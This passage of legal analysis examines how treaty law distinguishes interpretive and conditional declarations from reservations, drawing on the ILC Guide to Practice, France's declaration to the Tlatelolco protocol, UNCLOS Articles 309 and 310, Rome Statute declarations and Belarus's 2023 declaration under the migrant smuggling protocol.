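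They argued about it again the following year, as the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3022nd meeting* (2009) shows. McRae, by then a member of the Commission, called Pellet's view "a distinction without a difference". He said that a state that accepts a treaty only on one reading is trying to change what the treaty would mean if that reading did not prevail. If the reading proved correct, he added, the declaration would cause no problem, just as a reservation causes none when every party accepts it.

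Mahmoud Hmoud, another member, would have treated the declaration as a reservation only if another party or an authorised body rejected its reading of the treaty. Teodor Melescanu opposed rigidly aligning such declarations with reservations. He argued that states valued declarations for their flexibility and might as well make reservations if the same rules applied to both.

Hmoud's proposal is logical, but it would be hard to apply. If a tribunal rejected the reading fifteen years after the state joined, the twelve months for objecting would have passed long before anyone knew there was a reservation. Melescanu is right about what governments like, but that is a weak reason to give it to them, because a state that wants to be free of the treaty if its reading fails is asking for more than flexibility.

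Pellet moved close to McRae's position in 2010. He still maintained that a conditional declaration is equivalent to a reservation only if an impartial body finds its reading wrong, but because this might happen, he proposed applying the rules on reservations from the start. He also reported the narrower view of the legal writer Monika Heymann, who would treat the declaration as a reservation only under treaties that create a body to interpret them authoritatively. Her view would exclude declarations under most of the treaties where uncertainty about the correct reading lasts longest.

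The final Guide dropped the separate rules for these declarations but kept their separate name. For an official deciding how to respond to a notice, this is the result McRae wanted.

### France and the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America

The standard example of a conditional declaration concerns the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967 and made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Under Article 1, printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026), the parties must use the nuclear material and facilities under their jurisdiction only for peaceful purposes and prevent the testing, use, manufacture and acquisition of nuclear weapons in their territories.

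Two protocols extend the arrangement to outside states. Additional Protocol I is for states responsible for territories in the zone. In Additional Protocol II, nuclear-weapon states promise to respect the zone, not to contribute to violations of it, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* shows that Britain ratified the second protocol in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979.

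The treaty forbids reservations in Article 28, which was Article 27 until amendments changed the numbering. The ban also covers Protocol II, because Article 4 of that protocol expressly applies the treaty's provision on reservations. Protocol I applies only the treaty's provisions on ratification and denunciation, so a reservation to it would instead have to be compatible with its object and purpose.

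France attached a four-point declaration when it signed Protocol II in July 1973, and confirmed it on ratification. France interpreted the promise not to use nuclear weapons as leaving intact its right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and the treaty as leaving each party free to allow or refuse the transit of nuclear weapons. The treaty defines a party's territory partly by that party's own legislation, which France took to mean only legislation consistent with international law. France also declared that no later amendment to the treaty would bind it without its consent.

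France then said that if any party to the treaty or the protocol disputed even part of the declaration, both agreements would be "null and void" between France and that party. Pellet quotes this passage as indisputably conditional.

Under this clause, a Latin American government that contested France's view of transit would lose the French promise not to use nuclear weapons against it. France would lose very little, because Protocol II consists mainly of promises by nuclear-weapon states to Latin American ones. The sensible course for such a government was therefore probably to say nothing.

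Under guideline 1.4, the declaration must satisfy the rules on reservations, which it cannot do because Protocol II forbids all reservations. The Guide came decades after the declaration and does not bind France, which has not joined the Vienna Convention either. But the guideline's reasoning applies well here, because the four points are not equally strong. The reading on transit is well supported, because the commission that prepared the treaty recorded much the same view in its Final Act. The reading on self-defence is more doubtful. A right to defend oneself does not imply a right to use every weapon, and states can give up a weapon by treaty, as they did with chemical weapons. A promise not to use nuclear weapons also matters most in war, when each side usually claims to be defending itself.

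### The statements of the other nuclear-weapon states

The United States addressed some of the same issues without attaching a condition. In its 1971 declaration, published in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1971), it noted the Final Act's view that each party keeps the exclusive power to grant or deny transit to outside states. It added that if a party made an armed attack with the assistance of a nuclear-weapon state, the United States "would have to consider" the attack incompatible with that party's obligations under Article 1. The declaration does not specify the consequence, but it presumably means that the United States would no longer consider itself bound by its promise.

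Britain and the Soviet Union stated the consequence more directly. Britain said that it would be free to reconsider its commitment if a party committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-weapon state. The Soviet Union reserved the right to review its obligations in that case, or if a party acted incompatibly with its non-nuclear status. China added no such exception and promised never to use nuclear weapons against the Latin American countries or send them through the region.

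The Soviet Union contradicted France and the United States on transit, saying that permitting the transit of nuclear weapons in any form would be contrary to the treaty's objectives. Read literally, the French clause might then have applied between France and the Soviet Union, both parties to Protocol II. It would have had little effect, since the two states had few obligations to each other under these instruments.

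Guideline 1.4 does not cover these other statements, because none of them made consent depend on agreement with a particular reading. Under the general test of intended legal effect, there is still a reasonable case that the American, British and Soviet statements about parties with nuclear-armed allies were reservations, which Protocol II forbids. The promise in Protocol II has no exception for such parties. The United States tried to base one on Article 1, but a party that attacked with conventional weapons while a nuclear-armed ally helped it would not obviously have tested, used, made or acquired a nuclear weapon.

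Other parts of the American declaration raise no such problem. The United States undertook to treat territories covered by Protocol I the way Protocol II required it to treat the territories of the treaty's parties, while noting that it had no duty to do so. It also read the definition of nuclear weapons as including devices for peaceful explosions, which restricted the Latin American parties but had little effect on the United States. The Netherlands, responsible for Suriname and the Netherlands Antilles, made only a modest clarification when it signed Protocol I in 1968. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, it said that nothing in the protocol prejudiced its position on the parties' claims to sovereignty.

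Nuclear-weapon states have sought similar exceptions in other regions. When Britain ratified the protocols to the South Pacific treaty in 1997, it stated that its promise not to use nuclear weapons would not apply if a party to the treaty, in association with a nuclear-weapon state, attacked Britain or its allies. Britain did not present this as a reading of any particular phrase, which makes it easier to recognise as an exception. The states in the Southeast Asian zone had more leverage because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet signed. A signing ceremony planned for July 2012 did not go ahead after several nuclear-weapon states proposed to attach reservations or declarations.

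### OPANAL's request for withdrawal

The states of the Latin American zone have raised the matter through OPANAL, the agency that supervises the Treaty of Tlatelolco. They have repeatedly urged the nuclear-weapon states concerned to examine their declarations with the agency, with the aim of revising or withdrawing them. They were still making this request in the early 2020s, when the main declarations remained in place.

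They have had some wider support. In 2010, the parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) encouraged the states concerned to review any reservations related to nuclear-weapon-free zones. OPANAL also keeps the NPT parties informed of its work, for example through a memorandum its secretary-general prepared for the review conference planned for 2020.

A collective request from OPANAL has an advantage over individual protests because OPANAL is not a contracting party, so asking France to reconsider does not clearly trigger the French clause. But a request puts little pressure on a government that sees its declaration as part of the agreement. France could reasonably say that it joined on stated terms and that nobody rejected them at the time. The Latin American states could answer that Protocol II did not allow France to set terms, and that France had attached a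 penalty to rejecting them.

### Two states with the same reading

Suppose the poison treaty forbids reservations, and states A and B both declare on joining that "destroy" includes conversion into a harmless compound. Only B adds that it will not be bound if the word means anything else. Under the Guide, A has made a permissible interpretive declaration, while B has made a declaration that the treaty forbids.

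This looks unfair if the reading is right, because both states convert their poison and comply with the treaty, and their declarations differ only in a sentence that never has any effect. But the sentence matters if the reading is wrong. State A must then destroy its stocks another way, or it breaks the treaty. State B says it never agreed to use another method. The other parties destroyed their own poison in reliance on promises from both states, but only A's promise was firm.

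The stricter treatment of B is justified mainly because the other parties must decide how far to rely on B before anyone knows which reading is right, so B has shifted the risk of error to them. If B is confident in its reading, it can drop the condition and lose nothing. Otherwise, it is seeking protection against the treaty's actual meaning, which the parties agreed not to give each other.

The first of two reasonable objections is that A's promise may be less firm than it looks. Many treaties let a party withdraw, so A could leave if a tribunal rejected its reading. But withdrawal normally requires notice, and A would still be responsible for any breach before it left. State B, by contrast, would claim that it had never owed the duty.

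The second objection is harder to answer. State A's government may have privately decided never to destroy its poison by any other method, and left that out of its declaration because its lawyers knew the rules. A would then be treated more leniently than B because it was less frank. The Guide's method only partly solves this, since other governments must infer A's intention from the text of its declaration and the treaty. They could ask A whether its consent depends on the reading, as the maritime organisation's members asked India. If A says no, it will find it harder to claim later that it never agreed to the treaty's true meaning. If it says yes, it is in the same position as B.

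## How statements are classified when reservations are forbidden

Suppose a state joins the poison treaty, which forbids all reservations, and declares that it will carry out its duties "in keeping with the needs of national defence". This could mean that soldiers will guard the stocks until they are destroyed, or that the army will keep some of them. The declaration puts no condition on the state's consent. The ordinary test does little to classify it, because the words do not show whether the government wants an exception.

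Under the Guide's guideline 1.3.3, which the Centre for International Law reproduces, a statement about a provision that does not allow reservations "shall be presumed not to constitute a reservation". However, the statement is a reservation if it "purports to exclude or modify the legal effect" of the treaty for the state that made it.

The default covers treaties that ban every reservation and treaties that ban reservations only to certain provisions, as the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf did for its first three articles. It does not cover treaties that are silent on reservations, to which only the object-and-purpose test applies. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2582nd meeting* (1999), Commission member Raul Goco wondered whether silence might amount to a ban, giving the example of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which never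 mentions reservations. Another member, Chusei Yamada, replied that the Covenant contained no prohibition and that nobody had objected to Japan's reservations.

### The argument for the presumption

The Commission provisionally adopted a one-sentence version of the guideline in 1999 and explained it in a commentary published by the United Nations. It reasoned that when a treaty forbids reservations, a state may not make one but may still make an interpretive declaration. It also assumed that states intend to act lawfully, a premise it took from the legal writer D.W. Greig, who presumed that a state means to perform "an act permitted, rather than one prohibited". A reader who cannot tell which kind of statement a state has made should therefore assume it is an interpretive declaration.

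For support, the Commission cited the 1957 *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between Spain and France, in which the tribunal relied on the principle that bad faith is not presumed. Pellet had made the same point when he introduced his draft, saying that if a treaty prohibits reservations, one starts by assuming that its parties respect the prohibition.

This maxim supports the presumption less well than it seems to. When another member, Constantin Economides, worried that calling a declaration "impermissible" would imply bad faith, Pellet answered that impermissibility was objective and meant only that something was contrary to the law. He was right, and so an official can find that a declaration is a forbidden reservation without accusing anyone of bad faith. For example, if a treaty requires states to burn poison, a legal adviser who announces that the state will convert it instead, sincerely believing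 that conversion is just as good, has drafted a reservation in good faith.

Without the maxim, the second premise is a guess about how governments behave. A ban on reservations probably has two opposing effects. Governments that respect the ban stop filing reservations, which makes any given statement more likely to be a genuine interpretation. But the ban also gives governments like the one that wants its army to keep the poison more reason to disguise their reservations. Goco described this second effect, saying that a state might not want the notoriety of staying out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and that an interpretive declaration let it join while reading the treaty in its own way. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how burdensome the treaty is for a government and how embarrassing it would be to stay out.

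Greig also supported the presumption because it protects the declaring state. If its statement were a forbidden reservation, its whole acceptance of the treaty might be invalid. That is a real risk on some views of the law, though in *Belilos* the Strasbourg court held the declaration invalid and Switzerland still bound by the treaty. Giorgio Gaja, another member, connected the guideline with the principle of useful effect, which favours interpretations that give a text some effect. An interpretive declaration may influence how others read the treaty, whereas a forbidden reservation has no lawful effect.

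### The members' doubts

Peter Kabatsi objected that a state facing a ban on reservations should have only two choices, to accept the treaty or to stay out, and that the Guide should not be based on the possibility of a third. Pellet answered that states made forbidden reservations anyway, so lawyers needed to know how to treat them. His answer is a good reason for the guideline's second sentence but a rather awkward one for the first, which rests on the assumption that states generally do not make forbidden reservations.

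A month later, the members discussed a revised draft, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2598th meeting* (1999). Under that draft, the presumption held except "when it is established" that a statement aimed to exclude or modify the treaty's effect. Gerhard Hafner asked who would establish this, and by what procedure. Enrique Candioti, who chaired the drafting committee, said that no authority stood above the states, so each state that received such a statement would have to decide for itself. Husain Al-Baharna was not persuaded and wanted to remove the presumption. Igor Lukashuk suggested splitting the guideline in two and deleting the words about establishing the statement's aim.

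The version in the 1999 commentary dropped those words, and the final version of 2011 has two sentences. The deletion matters because, under the earlier wording, a government could have argued that its declaration remained an interpretation until somebody proved otherwise. Under the final wording, a declaration that aims at an exception is a reservation from the day the state makes it, even if no one has yet identified it as one.

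Hafner also complained that the presumption was only negative. A statement that is not a reservation need not be an interpretation. It may be a declaration of general policy, or information about how the state will carry out the treaty at home, which guideline 1.5.2 puts outside the Guide as long as the state's obligations to the other parties stay the same. The International Law Commission accepted this point and wrote in the commentary that the sole aim of the guideline on the presumption was to make clear that nobody may presume such a statement to be a reservation. This is weaker than the guideline itself, under which the statement is presumed not to be a reservation. The guideline should prevail where they differ, because commentaries carry less weight than guidelines, as the Commission explained when it introduced the finished Guide.

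### Whether the presumption rewards vague drafting

The presumption that a statement is not a reservation does not help a government that declares its army's stocks of a poison exempt, because the exception is obvious. It does help a government that words its statement more carefully and refers to "the needs of national defence", even though both may want to keep the same poison.

The Commission replied in its commentary that the presumption is rebuttable, although some members thought it too early to decide what should happen when someone rebuts it. This deals with the declaration about the army but is less useful against the one about national defence. A reader can apply the second sentence only after working out what the government intends, and the government worded the declaration vaguely to prevent that.

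A better reply is that a government gains little in law from a vague declaration. If the declaration is not a reservation, it does not reduce the state's obligations, and the army must give up its stocks like everyone else. A government that has benefited from the presumption cannot easily call its own declaration a reservation, as Switzerland did in Strasbourg, because the treaty forbids reservations. Greig thought that in exceptional cases other parties could also invoke estoppel, the rule that stops a party from going back on a position others have relied on, against a state that tried to relabel its own statement.

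The government does gain time, because under a treaty with no court and weak inspections, the army can keep its poison for years while diplomats discuss what the declaration meant. A busy foreign ministry can also cite the presumption as a respectable reason not to ask whether the treaty covers the army. But asking takes little effort, and if the state refuses to answer, the others have some evidence that its army is not covered.

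Greig pointed out that a supposed interpretation that turns out to be a reservation mainly harms the other parties. This is less of a worry when the treaty bans reservations, because the other parties' silence cannot make the reservation permissible. So an official risks little by using the presumption only when the ordinary test leaves real doubt.

### Articles 309 and 310 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea

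The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea distinguishes interpretive declarations from reservations. The states that negotiated it had traded concessions across many subjects. Coastal states gained wide economic zones, for example, and maritime powers secured rights of passage. A party that could drop the parts it disliked would have undone this bargain, so Article 309 forbids reservations and exceptions unless another article expressly permits them.

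Article 310 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a state to make declarations, "however phrased or named", when it signs, ratifies or accedes, for purposes such as harmonising its laws with the Convention. The declarations must not "purport to exclude or to modify the legal effect" of the Convention's provisions for that state. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste has an almost identical clause.

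The proviso in Article 310 uses the same test as the definition of a reservation, so it does not make classification easier. But the Commission read the article's list of occasions as limiting when a state may make a declaration, and recommended such limits to negotiators who wanted to avoid "anarchical interpretative declarations".

Article 310 also contains no presumption. It permits declarations on a condition, and one could reasonably expect a state relying on it to show that it meets that condition. On that view, a declaration that remained unclear after an honest attempt to understand it would fail under Article 310 but pass under guideline 1.3.3. The Convention does not settle who bears the burden of proof.

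Article 310 also refers to harmonising laws, which indicates that national laws are supposed to be adjusted to fit the Convention. A state may use a declaration to explain how it will make those changes. Iran said that its declarations were meant, among other things, to prevent later interpretations "in disharmony with national laws and regulations". This is close to the opposite of what Article 310 describes, since Iran wanted the Convention read to fit its laws. The Commission cited Iran's statement as an example of a conditional declaration.

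### The Philippine declaration on archipelagic waters

The Philippines made a similar but more detailed declaration when it signed the Convention in December 1982, and confirmed it on ratifying in May 1984.

The Philippine Constitution treats all the waters between the country's islands as internal waters, like a lake or a harbour, where foreign ships generally have no right to sail. The Convention classes them separately, as archipelagic waters. The archipelagic state has sovereignty over these waters, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning passage that does not threaten the state's peace, good order or security. Ships and aircraft also have a stronger right, archipelagic sea lanes passage, along the routes normally used for international navigation. Other states recognised archipelagic waters partly in return for this right.

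The Philippines declared that the concept of archipelagic waters is "similar to" that of internal waters under its Constitution, and that it exempts the straits joining these waters to the open sea from the right of transit passage. It also declared that signing would not impair its sovereign rights under the Constitution, and that the Convention should not be read as amending Philippine laws or decrees.

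The sentence about archipelagic waters is defensible on its own. "Similar" does not mean "identical", and the state has sovereignty over both kinds of water. Even the remark about straits is arguably correct, because under the Convention transit passage applies in ordinary international straits, and sea lanes passage replaces it within an archipelago. If the declaration had ended there, the presumption might have kept it from being classified as a reservation.

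The rest of the declaration makes that reading hard to defend. If the Convention left the Constitution's rules and every existing decree unchanged, the waters would still be internal, and foreign ships would need permission to cross them. The Philippines would then have fewer obligations than the Convention imposes, which is characteristic of a reservation.

The Soviet Union and several of its allies objected in 1985 on roughly these grounds. The Soviet Union argued that the declaration broke Article 309 and did not meet the proviso in Article 310, because the Philippines was refusing to respect the rules on archipelagic waters and intended to keep following its own law. Australia objected in 1988, pointing out that the Convention distinguishes archipelagic waters from internal waters and gives foreign ships different rights in each. It inferred from the declaration that the Philippines did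 not consider itself obliged to harmonise its law with the Convention.

The Philippines replied to Australia in October 1988. It maintained that its declaration was interpretive and complied with Article 310, but it also said that it intended to harmonise its legislation, was preparing laws on sea lanes passage, and would abide by the Convention. It thereby gave up most of what had made the declaration look like a reservation, and could hardly argue afterwards that its Constitution overrode the right of passage.

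The Philippines enacted its statute on archipelagic sea lanes in November 2024, thirty-six years after the reply and much later than the reply had implied. The objections did not obviously speed up the legislation, but they led to a written assurance that other states could rely on in the meantime.

### Uruguay and France under the Rome Statute

The 1998 Rome Statute created the International Criminal Court to try individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. Article 120 forbids reservations to the Statute. It has no provision like Article 310 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so whether a statement is a declaration or a reservation depends entirely on the general law of treaties.

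Uruguay ratified the Statute in June 2002 with what it called an interpretative declaration. It undertook to apply the Statute to the full extent of the state's powers, so far as it was competent, and in strict accordance with its Constitution. It added that within six months the government would send parliament a bill on cooperation with the Court.

Uruguay's statement is close to the hypothetical declaration about national defence. It may only describe domestic procedure, since most governments carry out treaties in accordance with their constitutions. Or it may mean that Uruguay will follow its Constitution where it conflicts with the Statute, for instance by refusing to surrender a suspect. Uruguay did not identify any conflict. Under guideline 1.3.3, then in its 1999 form, a reader in doubt should have presumed that the statement was not a reservation.

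Eight European governments did the reverse in 2003. Germany, for example, called the declaration a reservation that sought to limit the Statute's scope unilaterally. Sweden objected that the declaration referred generally to national law without describing its contents, which left it unclear how far Uruguay considered itself bound. The eight governments sensibly counted this vagueness against Uruguay, because a party cannot determine the extent of an exception that depends on another state's constitution. A state also may not use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty.

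Uruguay answered that its Constitution ranked above other laws, but that its declaration was not a reservation to the Statute and set no limits or conditions on applying it. It withdrew the declaration in 2008. Much as with the Philippines, the objectors had obtained an assurance that made the original wording fairly harmless. If they had followed the presumption, they might have asked a question instead of objecting and perhaps received the same answer, although Uruguay could have ignored a question more easily.

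France had ratified in June 2000, two years before Uruguay, with a far more specific declaration. Article 8 of the Statute defines war crimes, and its paragraph 2(b) lists those committed in international armed conflicts. France declared that Article 8, and this paragraph in particular, concerned only conventional weapons and neither regulated nor prohibited the possible use of nuclear weapons. Under the declaration, this would change only if nuclear weapons became subject to a comprehensive ban and the parties added them to an annex by amending the Statute.

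Part of France's reading is reasonable. The states at the Rome conference could not agree to list nuclear weapons among the prohibited ones, and the item in paragraph 2(b) on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering applies only to weapons that are comprehensively banned and listed in an annex. France could fairly say that the Statute does not make using a weapon a crime merely because it is nuclear.

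But France extended the conditions in that one item to the whole paragraph. Another item makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, and does not mention the type of weapon. On France's reading, a commander who knowingly did this could be guilty under paragraph 2(b) if he used artillery, but not if he used a nuclear warhead. The paragraph also lists poison and asphyxiating gases, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that it covers only conventional weapons. This part of the declaration looks like a reservation, because it would exclude a class of conduct that the definition of the crime includes. A defender could still answer that the conference had deliberately chosen not to address nuclear weapons and that France was recording that compromise.

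Other governments responded more mildly to France's statement. New Zealand declared that most of the war crimes in Article 8 do not depend on the type of weapon, and that limiting them to conventional weapons would be inconsistent with humanitarian law. Egypt stated that Article 8 applies regardless of the weapon used, even if it is nuclear. Sweden cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. None of them called the French statement a reservation, and apparently no party formally objected to it.

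Uruguay's vague sentence about its Constitution drew eight objections, while France's precise sentence about nuclear weapons drew contrary readings. The difference may be partly legal, since France made an argument about specific words in the treaty and Uruguay did not. Politics is at least as likely an explanation. Several of the governments that objected to Uruguay's statement were allies of France that relied on nuclear weapons for their own defence, and Britain had such weapons itself. If politics does explain the difference, governments are choosing which statements to contest more than they are applying a presumption about whether a statement is a reservation.

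### The High Seas Treaty

The 2023 agreement on marine life beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the High Seas Treaty, entered into force in January 2026. Its negotiators returned to the older, longer model. Article 70 forbids reservations and exceptions unless another article expressly permits them. Article 71 follows Article 310 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea almost word for word, with the same proviso, but also covers regional economic integration organisations such as the European Union.

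The treaty also permits one exception that shows how negotiators can reduce the demand for disguised reservations. Its rules on marine genetic resources, the genetic material of sea organisms, also cover the use of samples collected before the treaty entered into force. Some governments with large research or biotechnology sectors had reason to resist this. Article 10 lets a party exclude such use by making a written exception when it signs or joins.

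Under guideline 1.1.6, a statement made under a treaty clause that allows exceptions is a reservation authorised by the treaty. A government that wants to protect its old samples therefore need not declare that it "understands" "utilization" to mean future samples only. It can ask for the exception openly, and the other parties know from the start which samples it has excluded.

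## Who may treat a declaration as a reservation, and what follows

Suppose three governments reply to a state's declaration that "stocks" in the poison treaty excludes old buried shells. The first agrees. The second answers that "stocks" includes any shell whose location a state knows, buried or not. The third says that the state is trying to escape part of its duty to destroy its poison and has therefore made a reservation, which the treaty forbids.

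The Guide, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, calls agreement with an interpretive declaration an "approval" (guideline 2.9.1). It calls disagreement with the declaration's interpretation an "opposition", whether or not the disagreeing government proposes another interpretation (2.9.2). If a government "purports to treat" the declaration as a reservation, the Guide calls this a "recharacterization" (2.9.3).

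A government that opposes an interpretive declaration accepts that it is an interpretation but disagrees with it. A government that recharacterizes the declaration treats it as a reservation. The difference matters because a state can refuse treaty relations with another state if it objects to that state's reservation, but not if it only disagrees with an interpretation.

### How governments have replied

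The International Law Commission surveyed these replies in 2009 and found almost no approvals. One of the few came from Israel, which said that Egypt's declaration on the Strait of Tiran, made under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, matched its own position. Oppositions were more common but still sporadic. Syria, for example, declared that the Vienna Convention's article on treaties procured by force also covers economic and political coercion, and Britain answered that this misstated what the Vienna conference had decided.

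Some replies are hard to classify. Germany made a declaration about landlocked states' right of transit to the sea, and the Czech Republic answered that nobody could interpret it, with regard to the Czech Republic, in a way that contradicted the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Commission could not easily tell whether this was an opposition or a recharacterization. Norway told France that it understood its statement about a treaty on pollution from ships to be a declaration and not a reservation, which was an easy and rather clever way to hold France to its own label.

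A government that treats a declaration as a reservation usually objects to it in the same note. When Malaysia joined the 1973 convention on crimes against diplomats and other protected persons, it declared that it would apply Article 7, which requires states to extradite or prosecute suspects, subject to its domestic law. Germany replied that it was impossible to tell how far Malaysia meant to change its obligations. It called the declaration a reservation incompatible with the convention's object and purpose and objected to it, but kept the convention in force between the two states.

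Pakistan's declaration to the 1997 convention against terrorist bombings drew a much larger response, from nineteen states. Pakistan declared that nothing in the convention applied to struggles, including armed struggle, for self-determination against foreign occupation or domination. Austria, for example, considered the declaration "in fact a reservation" that sought to limit the convention's scope unilaterally. The ordinary test supports Austria, because the declaration removed a whole class of attacks from the convention rather than explaining any of its terms.

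The same convention exempts certain activities of armed forces, and Egypt said that it would accept the exemption only where those forces respected international law. Germany saw this as an attempt to widen the convention's scope rather than narrow it, so the statement would not be a reservation. Germany read the statement as binding Egypt's own forces and refused to let it apply to German ones.

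### Who may reply, and when

Any party, or any state or organisation entitled to become one, may approve, oppose or recharacterize a declaration at any time (2.9.4). Ethiopia opposed Yemen's declaration on the law of the sea although it had not ratified the Convention, and the UN Secretary-General accepted its communication. A reply should preferably be in writing (2.9.5), give reasons where possible (2.9.6), and go through the same channels as a reservation (2.9.7). Most of this is advice, but it is useful because a declaring state that knows the others' exact concerns can revise or withdraw its text. These replies are not subject to any conditions of permissibility (3.6).

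A government that wants to treat a declaration as a reservation should apply the ordinary test of intended legal effect, including the presumption for treaties that forbid reservations. The guideline uses only the word "should", but the Commission pointed out that a government that ignores the test takes a risk, because any court that later hears the dispute ought to apply it.

A government may call a declaration a reservation at any time, even ten years after receiving it, but an objection made after the usual twelve months does not have all the normal legal effects. If the treaty permits the reservation, a government that first challenges the declaration in the third year may show that it was a reservation but still be told that it accepted the reservation by staying silent. The government could fairly answer that the label had misled it, but a cautious ministry would object within the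 twelve months. The delay matters less under a treaty that forbids reservations, because silence cannot make a prohibited reservation valid.

A recharacterization binds neither the declaring state nor the other parties. The Commission's 2009 draft defined it as a statement by which a state "treats" a declaration as a reservation. The final version changed this to "purports to treat", which makes it clearer that the statement is not binding. If one government calls the declaration about buried shells a reservation and another calls it an interpretation, each has only stated an opinion. In the Commission's view, only an impartial third party with the power to decide can resolve the disagreement.

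### What depositaries, treaty bodies and courts can decide

The depositary sees every statement first but has little power over it beyond checking its form (2.1.7). According to the International Law Commission, the UN Secretary-General refuses an instrument of ratification only if the accompanying statement is, on its face, undoubtedly an unauthorised reservation. In doubtful cases the Secretary-General may ask for clarification, but does not do so systematically and leaves other states to object. A well-disguised reservation is meant to create such doubt, so the depositary will normally let it through.

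The Council of Europe's Secretary General follows a similar practice but can consult the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit. In an earlier draft, the Commission wanted all depositaries to raise manifestly impermissible reservations with their authors, but the final Guide omits this.

Some treaties create a body to monitor compliance. Such a body may assess reservations as far as its work requires, but its assessment has no more legal force than the document that contains it (3.2.1). The Human Rights Committee, for instance, can only make recommendations, so its view that a declaration is really a reservation has only the force of a recommendation. States must consider such views (3.2.3) but keep their own right to assess reservations (3.2.4). The Guide advises negotiators who set up a monitoring body to specify its powers over reservations (3.2.2), since leaving them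 unspecified has caused long disagreements.

If a court or arbitral tribunal has power to bind the parties to a dispute and must assess the reservation to decide the case, it can settle the matter, but only for those parties (3.2.5). The Strasbourg court could therefore rule on the Swiss declaration in *Belilos*. National courts sometimes assess reservations as well, and Swiss courts have done so.

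States have considered letting the parties decide collectively. At the Vienna conference in 1968, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea proposed that if a majority of the parties objected to a reservation, the reserving state's act of joining should have no legal effect. The delegates rejected this by 48 votes to 14, with 25 abstentions. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination does treat a reservation as incompatible if two-thirds of the parties object. The Commission doubted that such clauses make governments more vigilant. Two-thirds is also a high threshold, since states do not readily object to reservations, as Waldock told the Vienna conference.

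Most classifications remain unsettled because a binding answer requires a court with jurisdiction over both states, a dispute that one of them is willing to bring, and a case whose outcome depends on the classification. Many governments refuse the jurisdiction of international courts when they join a treaty, and few would sue over a short declaration that has not yet harmed them. The parties usually exchange diplomatic notes and continue to disagree.

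### Belarus and the migrant smuggling protocol

One recent declaration has reached the International Court of Justice. It concerns the UN protocol against the smuggling of migrants, adopted in 2000 and in force since January 2004 (United Nations, *Protocol against the Smuggling of Migrants by Land, Sea and Air*). The Council of the EU's *Proposed reaction of the EU to the ‘Interpretative Declaration’* (2024) reproduces the relevant text.

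Under Article 20(2) of the protocol, parties that cannot settle a dispute by negotiation within a reasonable time must go to arbitration if one of them asks. If they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, either may take the dispute to the Court. Article 20(3) lets a state opt out of this procedure when it signs or joins, and the other parties are then not bound by the procedure towards that state. Under Article 20(4), the state may withdraw this reservation at any time by notifying the UN Secretary-General.

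Lithuania opted out of Article 20(2) by reservation when it ratified in May 2003. Belarus joined the following month without a reservation. For twenty years, neither could use the article against the other. Lithuania withdrew its reservation on 12 May 2023, after accusing Belarus of helping smugglers send migrants across their border.

Belarus responded on 31 July 2023 with an "interpretative declaration". It declared that Article 20, read in good faith, does not oblige a party to go to the Court over a dispute with a state that has withdrawn its opt-out if the dispute arose, or became the subject of negotiation or arbitration, "before, on, or immediately after the withdrawal of such a reservation". The declaration did not name Lithuania but closely described its position.

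The classification matters more than usual here because of the declaration's date. Belarus was not late if it was only interpreting the protocol. But if the declaration was a reservation, Lithuania's objection of 7 September 2023, recorded in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2023), should have been enough to defeat it, because a single objection normally defeats a late reservation (2.3).

Belarus could point out that the Vienna definition covers only statements made while joining a treaty, so a statement made in 2023 cannot be a reservation. This would not help it much, because a party that has already joined cannot release itself from an obligation by a unilateral statement of any other kind.

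Belarus's reading is not absurd, because a lawyer could argue in good faith that Lithuania's new consent to the Court does not cover a dispute that already existed. Andrei Papkou, who heads the Belarusian foreign ministry's treaty department, defended the reading in Reform.news' *Belarusian Foreign Ministry Outlines Progress of ICJ Proceedings in Lithuania’s Case*. He said that Lithuania withdrew its reservation only after presenting its claims and starting negotiations, and he questioned whether the withdrawal could have retroactive effect and whether the two states were on an equal footing. Lithuania had indeed protected itself from being sued for two decades and then chose when to give up that protection.

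But Article 20(2) applies to "any dispute", without specifying when it must have arisen. The words "immediately after" are even harder to defend, because once the withdrawal has taken effect, both states have accepted the procedure, and nothing in Article 20 exempts either of them for a further period. At least that part of the declaration looks like an exception.

The EU is itself a party to the protocol, and it deposited its reply on 26 July 2024, according to the United Nations' *European Union* (2024). That was five days short of a year after the declaration. In a draft that the Council of the EU circulated two days before the deposit, the EU said that the declaration "amounts to a reservation" and gave three reasons for rejecting it: it was late, the protocol did not permit reservations of that kind, and it was contrary to the protocol's object and purpose.

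Only the argument about lateness is strong. The EU treated the declaration as a reservation to Article 20(4), on withdrawing reservations, and said that the protocol permits reservations only to Article 20(2). But Article 20(3) permits that reservation without excluding others. The declaration is also more simply read as a partial opt-out from Article 20(2), which Belarus could have made in 2003. In a comment on the draft, France criticised the argument about object and purpose, noting that the protocol itself lets states refuse the Court's jurisdiction. France thought the real problem was that the reservation was late.

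The draft also opposed the Belarusian reading in case it was an interpretation. It argued that under the Vienna Convention a state may withdraw a reservation without anyone's consent, and that the withdrawal takes effect for another party when that party receives notice. Combining a recharacterization with an opposition is sensible because the reply still opposes the interpretation if a court finds that it is not a reservation.

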